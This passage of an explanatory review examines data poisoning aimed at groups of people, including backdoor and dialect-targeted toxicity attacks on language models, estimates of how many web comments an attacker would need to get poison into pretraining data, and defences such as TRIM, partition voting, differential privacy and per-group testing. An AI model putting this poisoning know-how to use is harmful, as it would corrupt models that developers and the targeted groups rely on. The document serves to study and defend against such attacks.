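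The experiments with ordinary names don't settle whether the finding extends to large language models. In the test by Bowen and colleagues, the poison consisted of questions about Biden with hostile answers, and the clean examples were passages from books. Little or nothing in the fine-tuning data therefore contradicted the hostile answers, much as if his name were a rare trigger. The pretraining data presumably included a lot of text about Biden, but that may offer little protection. Wan and colleagues made the phrase "this talentless actor" count as positive with 100 examples, despite what the model had already learned about those words.

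The pretraining experiments of Graf and colleagues are more informative, since ordinary web text does mention Boeing, Airbus and the other companies. The larger model in the matched comparison was trained on about eleven times as much clean text, presumably including more about these companies, yet the same amount of poison shifted its preference about as much. This counts against the simple majority rule. However, the researchers tested each pretrained model with questions in the same style as the poison, and the style may have acted partly as a trigger. This could also explain why so little of the effect remained after fine-tuning.

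Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by varying the number of clean training documents about a topic independently of model size and total data. If the amount of poison required rises with the number of clean documents on the topic but not with the amount of other text, then attacking a group takes more poison than backdoor results suggest.

A backdoor could also target a natural group. Souly and colleagues point out in a footnote that the trigger could be a feature of how people write, such as a syntactic pattern shared by users from one socio-economic group. That would effectively be a subpopulation attack, but they did not test it.

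### When clean data are scarce

The amount of clean data about a topic also matters in Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, published in September. The theory concerns general damage, not backdoors or groups. If ε is the share of training data that is poisoned, the quantity of interest is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

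The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades as poison becomes rarer. In the simplest theory, it should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that distance because the clean model is at a smooth minimum of the loss. Halder and colleagues measured non-integer exponents in language models, so they looked for a model of learning that could produce them.

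In their model, a learner estimates P separate quantities from D examples, each of which carries information about only one quantity. The clean examples vary greatly in strength. The probability that one exceeds a strength t is t<sup>−q</sup>, so when q is low, more of the information comes from a few extreme examples. Poisoned examples carry a false value, and the learner limits their effect by clipping every example at a strength τ. A higher τ preserves more of the rare, informative examples but also increases the influence of each poisoned example.

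The outcome depends on D/P, the average number of examples per quantity. If this stays fixed, each quantity has only a handful of clean examples, and a single poisoned one can distort the estimate badly. Apart from constants, the damage is

$$\tau^{-q} + \varepsilon\tau^2$$

where the first term is the information lost through clipping. The second is the share of quantities hit by poison, which is proportional to ε, times the squared error on each. The best choice of τ balances the two terms and gives damage proportional to ε<sup>q/(q+2)</sup>.

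With ample data, every quantity has many clean examples to dilute the poison. The two sources of error then add up before squaring:

$$\big(\tau^{-(q-1)} + \varepsilon\tau\big)^2$$

The best τ now gives damage proportional to ε<sup>2−2/q</sup>. For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when data are scarce and 1 when they are ample, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth in the scarce case and to a hundredth in the ample one. For q below about 1.24, scarce data give the higher exponent. Simulations of the model confirmed both exponents.

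The quantities in this model resemble subpopulations, although Halder and colleagues do not present them that way. When data are scarce, poison greatly harms a few quantities and leaves most untouched, so an average would hide the damage. The resemblance suggests that a small amount of poison does the most harm on topics with little clean text. It doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable, because developers usually increase the training data along with the number of parameters.

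In the researchers' own pretraining runs, larger models had higher values of both C and a at comparable points in training. A higher C means more damage when poison is plentiful, while a higher a means the damage falls faster as poison becomes rarer. A larger model could therefore be more sensitive than a small one at a high poison rate and less sensitive at a very low one.

In runs with a 774-million-parameter model, both values also drifted during training, so sensitivity to poison depends on training progress as well as model size. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time works like the clipping level τ, since longer training lets the model learn weaker signals in the clean data but also gives poison more time to take effect. That link relies on assumptions about language models that they have not established, and they caution that the power law may not hold at very low poison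 rates.

### Poison aimed at a dialect

The experiment that comes closest to an attack on a group of people used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired AAVE prompts with toxic responses based on ten racial stereotypes. They mixed these pairs with ordinary prompts and responses from a public dataset and fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the mixture. They then used a program called Detoxify to score the toxicity of the models' responses to prompts in AAVE and to the same prompts in Standard American English (SAE).

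| Poisoned examples (approximate clean examples) | 1 billion, AAVE | 1 billion, SAE | 3 billion, AAVE | 3 billion, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (4,000) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 (4,000) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 (4,000) | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 (4,000) | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 (15,000) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 (15,000) | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 (15,000) | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

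In every poisoned model, responses to AAVE were more toxic than responses to SAE, and with 200 poisoned examples the gap was sometimes very large. This is good evidence that poisoning can target text written in a particular way. The effect also spread beyond AAVE, since the smaller model's toxicity for SAE rose to 11.5 in one case. When asked for racist content, the clean models refused, but the poisoned models produced racial slurs that were not in the poisoned data. The attack therefore seems to have weakened the models' safety training as well as changing how they respond to AAVE.

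Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but their toxicity scores don't support this. The larger model was more toxic towards AAVE in only three of the six poisoned conditions. It also had a higher score before poisoning, and poisoning raised its score more than the smaller model's in only two conditions. In the other four, poisoning lowered the larger model's score.

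Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples consistently explains the scores. When the researchers kept the number of poisoned examples at 200 and increased the clean data from about 4,000 to 15,000, the smaller model's score rose from 23.8 to 66.1 and the larger model's fell from 35.1 to 2.4. These swings suggest that chance differences between training runs had a large effect.

A second test, in which GPT-4o judged whether responses contained stereotypes, supported the claim about size more strongly. The larger model peaked at 72% stereotyped responses with 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones, and Abbas and colleagues report more exaggerated responses from it than from the smaller model under comparable conditions. Two model sizes are still too few to establish a trend. The experiment also does not show how clean data about a group affect an attack, because the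 ordinary prompts probably contained little AAVE to counteract the poison.

### Getting poison into pretraining data

An attacker who plants text on the web cannot be sure that it will reach a model. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for comments posted on other people's websites, multiplying the probabilities of three steps. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, 3.4% had a recognisable comment system. When the researchers replaced existing comments with poison in saved copies of such pages, 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived conversion to plain text. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages:

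$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of pages could therefore carry a poisoned comment into the training data. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection whose filters the researchers used. An attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages through, which could be done with automated commenting. Poisoned advertisements would not get through, because the archived pages do not include their text.

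This estimate probably understates the work required. The injected comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Planting the same total number of poisoned tokens would take about 8,400 comments and attempts on more than 6 million pages. Nobody has established whether the number of documents or the number of tokens is the better measure for comments like these. Graf and colleagues also didn't post comments on live websites, where bot protection could block many attempts. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than the ones they tested.

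The type of poison also affects whether an attack succeeds. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, this removed gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived. An attack on a group would probably use natural sentences too, so rewriting may stop it less often than it stops an artificial trigger.

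Graf and colleagues argue that speakers of languages with little text online may be more exposed, because an attacker can more easily poison a large share of that text. If one page in 100,000 discusses a certain vaccine, a language with 10 million pages has about 100 pages about it, and a language with 10 billion has about 100,000. A few hundred false pages would outnumber the accurate ones in the first language and be hard to notice in the second.

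They did not test this, and their filters kept only pages that were probably in English. The additional risk depends on whether clean text counteracts poison in the way the natural-group hypothesis predicts. If only the number of poisoned documents matters, 250 of them would do the same harm in either language. A model trained on many languages might also apply what it learned about the vaccine in English to questions in the smaller language, which would give speakers of that language some protection.

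## Whether the attack can be prevented or detected

Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no training program can protect every group from a subpopulation attack. They also tested existing defences and got mixed results. Some newer training methods guarantee that a limited number of poisoned records cannot change a prediction, but attacks on groups often use more than that number. A developer can also look for the damage directly, but this requires trustworthy labels for the group that was attacked.

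### The impossibility theorem

In the proof by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker finds the smallest group in the training set, copies its records, and adds the copies with the opposite labels. Suppose the group is 100 loan applicants, all correctly labelled "will repay". After the attack, the training set contains each applicant twice, once with each label. It would be the same if the correct label were "won't repay" and the attacker had added the "will repay" copies. A program given only the training set can't tell these cases apart, so it can't be right in both.

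The theorem concerns a training set of n records from k groups. The smallest group has at most n/k records, so the attacker never needs more than n/k copies. After the attack, a locally dependent learner gives the group its original label with a probability below one half. However, equal numbers of each label create a tie, and a learner with a fixed rule for ties might pick the right label. Adding one more poisoned record removes the tie.

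If the smallest group makes up a share γ of the population, fewer than 2γn poisoned records are enough with a probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-\gamma n/2}$$

With 1,000 records, five groups and a smallest group of 1%, an attack with 20 records is enough with a probability of 99.3%. The n/k rule alone would give 200 records.

The proof assumes that groups don't overlap, that the learner is fully locally dependent, and that no one supplies further information. Real groups usually overlap, so correct labels for the rest of one group are evidence about the members it shares with another.

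Jagielski and colleagues name two ways around the theorem, one of which is that the learner may not treat each group separately. Some groups resisted their attacks, which suggests that real models often don't treat groups separately. But a model that relies on a group's neighbours will also do worse on groups that really differ from their neighbours.

The other way is for people to check the model against a diverse, carefully annotated validation set of records kept out of training. This adds information the attacker did not control, but the developer has to know which groups might be attacked and pay for the annotation.

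The theorem also assumes the attacker can add as many poisoned records as the group has clean ones, so it doesn't rule out a defence against smaller attacks.

### Four defences tested in 2021

TRIM removes the records that a model finds hardest to fit. If the developer suspects m poisoned records in a training set of n, the procedure is:

1. Train a model on all the records.
2. Calculate the model's loss on every record, including any dropped earlier.
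3. Keep the n − m records with the lowest loss and retrain on those.
4. Repeat until the selection stops changing, or for at most five rounds in these tests.

SEVER works similarly but examines gradients. A record's gradient shows how training on that record would change the model's parameters, and SEVER drops the records whose gradients are unusually large in a shared direction.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods designed to find backdoors, examine a network's representations of its training data. Activation clustering divides the records that share a label into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the records that lie furthest along it.

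Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned records, which a real developer wouldn't know. The table shows target damage to the small face model on UTKFace, for four of the groups that the attack damaged most when no defence was used.

| Attack | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, α = 2 | 48% | −2% | 17% |
| Group 2, α = 2 | 31% | 6% | 17% |
| Group 3, α = 2 | 29% | 19% | 18% |
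| Group 4, α = 2 | 24% | 26% | 18% |
| Average of four groups, α = 2 | 33% | 12% | 18% |
| Average of four groups, α = 1 | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Average of four groups, α = 0.5 | 13% | 2% | 5% |

TRIM removed all the damage to one group and slightly increased the damage to another. Jagielski and colleagues stress this inconsistency, but both defences usually reduced the damage, TRIM in 9 of 12 cases across the three poisoning ratios and SEVER in 11.

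These figures probably overstate how well both defences work. The researchers chose the groups with the highest damage, and chance had presumably raised some of those scores, so a second training run might have shown less damage even without a defence. On the film reviews at α = 2, TRIM did not reduce the damage to the small model, and it reduced the damage to the large one by only about 8%.

### Why TRIM can discard the honest records

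TRIM relies on poisoned records having the highest losses. Jagielski and colleagues show how this can fail using an example with three groups of 20 records each, where the attacker adds 30 poisoned records to one group. If a model makes the same prediction for every record in that group, it will assign a probability of about 0.6 to the attacker's label. A poisoned record then has a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, while an honest record has a higher loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

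When TRIM is set to drop 30 records, it drops all 20 honest members of the group and ten other records. The group's remaining records all have false labels, so retraining raises the model's loss on the honest members further, and TRIM never restores them. With ten poisoned records instead of 30, the losses would be about 1.10 for the poisoned records and 0.41 for the honest ones, and TRIM would work as intended.

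By this reasoning, TRIM should always fail at α = 2, yet it protected the worst-hit group of faces. That model was probably not fully locally dependent. Correct labels on similar faces outside the group may have kept the loss on clean points low and made the poison easier to identify. If larger models rely more on each group's own labels, TRIM should work less well on them, but the film review results don't show this, and nobody has tested TRIM on the large face model.

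The model's ordinary mistakes also make TRIM less effective. The small face model was 84.6% accurate on test data. If it was about as accurate on its 7,000 training photographs, it misclassified roughly 1,000 of them, and TRIM could easily drop some of those instead of a few dozen poisoned ones.

### Why backdoor detectors found little

The tests of activation clustering and spectral signatures used the worst-hit group on each dataset.

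| Dataset and model | Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, small, α = 1 | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 3.8% |
| UTKFace, small, α = 1 | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
| IMDB, large, α = 2 | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6% | 47.7% | 1.3% |
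| IMDB, large, α = 2 | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 0.6% |

On UTKFace, activation clustering removed every poisoned photograph, but only a few dozen of the roughly 1,800 photographs it removed were poisoned. Accuracy on the targeted group hardly recovered because the model had lost so many clean examples. On the film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the data but only 13.3% of the poison, slightly less than deleting reviews at random would have removed.

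Poisoned inputs in a backdoor attack share a trigger that clean inputs lack, but label flipping uses ordinary inputs, so methods that look for unusual inputs are unlikely to detect it.

The attacker in these tests also did not try to evade the defences. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) point out that defences based on rules of thumb have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

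### Voting among models trained on separate data

A certified defence comes with a proof that a certain amount of poison cannot change a given prediction, however cleverly the attacker chooses it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed one that limits how far each poisoned record can reach:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of k parts. The rule uses only the record itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding poison can't move honest records to another part.
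2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All k models vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

An added record can affect only one model and therefore one vote. Suppose 36 of 50 models label a picture "car", 12 label it "truck" and two choose something else. If the attacker turns 12 "car" votes into "truck" votes, the result is 24 to 24. If ties go to "car", no set of 12 added records can change the prediction. Apart from ties, the number of added or deleted records that a prediction is certain to withstand is

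$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{votes for the winner} - \text{votes for the runner-up}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that related methods also rely on limiting the number of models each record can influence.

This number cannot exceed k/2, so stronger guarantees require more models. But each model then trains on less data and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of German traffic signs.

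| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Added or deleted records that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

### What the guarantee means for a group

The guarantee applies to each input separately, and it still holds when an attacker targets many inputs at once. If the ensemble correctly labels 80% of a group's test records, and each of those correct predictions is proven to withstand 20 poisoned records, then no set of 20 poisoned records can push accuracy on the group's test records below 80%.

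The proof guarantees that half the test images withstand nine added images. At α = 1, an attack on one of the most damaged CIFAR-10 clusters added about 127, roughly 14 times as many. The proof does not rule out an attack of that size, though the attack could still fail.

Splitting the training data among several models that vote may also give a small group weaker guarantees than the dataset as a whole. If a developer divides 314 comments about Buddhists among 50 models, each model gets about six. If the training set contains one photograph of a snowy owl in flight, only one model learns from it, and the other 49 can outvote that model. Voting keeps any single record, true or false, from deciding a prediction, so it loses some of the accuracy that comes from memorising rare examples.

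A conjecture by Wang, Levine and Feizi suggests that the attack is hard to prevent. Under the conjecture, if a model needs n examples to learn to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned records. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that a defense can come within a constant factor of this limit by splitting the training set into about N/n parts, training the most data-efficient learner on each part, and having the resulting models vote.

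For a rare group, n is large. If the group makes up one record in 1,000 and a learner has to see five members to recognise it, the learner needs about 5,000 examples. A training set of 50,000 is then enough for only ten such models. An attacker would have to corrupt about five of those models, although the training set contains 50 members of the group.

### Certificates for label changes, and results from 2025 and 2026

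Stronger guarantees are possible if the attacker can only change labels. Levine and Feizi trained every model on all the inputs without their labels, but divided the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and the predictions for half the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels.

This version covers the label-flipping attacks of Gupta and colleagues but not the attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, who added new records. It fails against added records since the developer assigns labels to parts by their position in a sorted list of inputs, and one inserted record would shift every later position.

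Both versions assume that a single poisoned record is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many label changes each model can withstand, then found the fewest changes that would overturn the vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the current winner. The original guarantee covers three changed labels. If switching each model requires 40 changed labels, the attacker must change 160 labels to switch the four models needed, so the prediction can withstand 159.

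On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation could withstand up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median, than 1,000 models. Using fewer models could help rare groups because each model would be trained on more of their members, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not focus on groups. Their main results also use an idealised network of infinite width, for which the calculation is exact.

Certificates for individual networks have been less practical. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe two from 2025. LabelCert, by Sabanayagam and colleagues, is exact but can handle only a few hundred training records. A method by Sosnin and colleagues tracks how far poison could move a network's parameters, but after a few training steps the range can become too wide to guarantee anything.

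Scarce labels remain a problem for newer methods. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to networks that learn from linked records. When an attacker could change both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten parts, which gave almost no usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

Voting can work better in practice than its guarantee suggests. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that inserted a chosen subject into the responses of a language model with about a billion parameters. The attack poisoned 10% of the examples that teach the model which responses people prefer. The paper compared a single model with an ensemble of 20 that voted on each word or piece of a word.

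| Subject | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% |

These figures are for models set to produce fairly predictable text. When the output was more random, the attack succeeded up to 47.0% of the time against one model and at most 3.0% of the time against the ensemble.

If the poison was spread evenly, it reached all 20 models, so the guarantee can't explain the improvement. The improvement may have occurred because each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. This would fit the finding that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. But the experiment tested whether a subject appeared in responses, not whether the model made errors on one group's ordinary inputs.

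### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which can keep a model from memorising individual labels, also gives some protection against poisoning. In its simplest form, it guarantees that if two training sets D and D′ differ by one record, then for any outcome S of training,

$$\Pr[\text{outcome } S \text{ from } D] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome } S \text{ from } D']$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The same limit applies to poisoning, because the outcome could be that the model misclassifies a certain person. But the limit covers only one record at a time, so for r poisoned records the factor becomes e<sup>rε</sup>.

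Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data has a 5% chance of misclassifying the person. One poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 5.5%, and ten can raise it to at most 13.6%. With 30, the limit exceeds 100%, so it offers no protection. If ε is 1, three poisoned records are enough to push the limit above 100%. Most attacks on groups use dozens or hundreds of poisoned records.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping the size of each record's gradient and adding random noise to each training step. The cap limits how much one poisoned record can change the model, but 200 records that all change it in the same direction can still have a large combined effect.

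The cap and the noise also affect honest records. The noise is equally strong regardless of a group's size, so it can drown out a small group's influence. Records that the model fits badly have large gradients, so the cap reduces their influence more. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that private training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. Their private model for classifying faces as male or female was much less accurate for Black people than for white people, and the gap was larger than without privacy. A developer who uses this method to protect a small group from poisoning could therefore make the model less accurate for that group.

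### Checking accuracy by group

A developer can also look for damage after training by testing the model on each group. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy on a group from 90% to 70%. With 50 test records from that group, the expected number of errors rises from 5 to 15, which is usually noticeable. With ten records, it rises from 1 to 3, a difference that can happen by chance.

The table shows what happens if the developer raises an alarm when errors reach a chosen number. It assumes that errors are independent and that the developer knows the group's normal accuracy is 90%.

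| Test records in the group | Errors that raise an alarm | False alarm for an unharmed group | Chance of detecting the attack | Expected false alarms among 1,024 unharmed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 96% | 25 |
| 50 | 13 | 0.1% | 78% | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 7.0% | 62% | 72 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 35% | 13 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2% | 15% | 2 |

A developer who suspects that one group has been targeted has a good chance of catching the attack with 50 test records from that group. Running the same check on all 1,024 groups defined by ten yes-or-no attributes would raise about 25 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce that to one but miss more than a fifth of attacks. Checking every group would also require at least 51,200 test records, at 50 per group, which is more than the whole UCI Adult dataset contains.

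The developer usually doesn't know the group's normal accuracy either. Without a clean model for comparison, 70% accuracy may look like ordinary unfairness. In the pruning experiments by Hooker and colleagues, unpruned networks missed 62.7% of blond men with no attacker involved. Low accuracy is worth investigating whatever the cause, but the remedy may differ. Collecting more data often helps an underrepresented group, but it could make matters worse if the attacker controls the source.

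The test labels must also be trustworthy. If a developer sets aside part of a poisoned collection as test data, about two thirds of the test labels for a group attacked at α = 2 will be false. A model that misclassifies the whole group would score about 67% on the group's test records, while a model that classifies it correctly would score about 33%. Carefully annotating the test data prevents this mistake.

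### Checking the labels within a group

Gupta and colleagues think data cleaning is often inadequate, especially when the attacker's changes are subtle. But an attack that is hard to see in the whole dataset can be obvious within the group it targets. At α = 2, their attack on comments about Buddhists gave false labels to 209 of the 269,037 comments in the training set, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one of them on average.

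But if a person reread ten randomly chosen comments from the 354 that mention Buddhists, about six would have false labels. Readers might disagree about some comments, but ordinary disagreement is unlikely to explain so many errors.

A developer who doesn't know which group to check could sort the training data into clusters, as an attacker would, and relabel ten records from each. With 100 clusters, that is 1,000 records. This should be a fairly easy way to find attacks whose poisoned records make up a large share of a cluster, though none of these studies tried it. It also requires labels that a person can check, and nobody can tell from a census record alone whether someone's income was above $50,000.

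### Tracing where the data came from

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from, when the developer collected it, and who labelled it. If one group's errors come mostly from a single contributor, the developer can remove that contributor's records and retrain. A digital fingerprint of each file, calculated when someone adds it to a dataset, shows whether the file has changed since then, but not whether it was already poisoned.

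Provenance could also strengthen partition voting. If a developer assigned all the records from one source to the same part, an attacker who controlled that source could affect only one vote, however many records they added. The guarantee would then depend on the number of poisoned sources instead of the number of poisoned records. This fails if an attacker can pose as many different sources, which is easy when anyone can open an account.

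The level of detail also matters, because a list of web addresses can identify the site that hosted a comment but not the person who wrote it.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 5 explicitly covers data poisoning. It requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attempts to manipulate the training data or pretrained components.

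These rules require measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but they don't prescribe a particular defence or set a minimum accuracy for each group. It is therefore unclear whether a developer who checks only overall accuracy would comply.

Article 15 does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by their own safety legislation, such as medical devices and toys, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

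The Omnibus may make testing by group easier. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that more developers and users of AI systems may now process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Bias checks could also reveal the effects of poisoning.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit-scoring model released in November 2027 without meeting Article 15, as long as the model's design did not change significantly.
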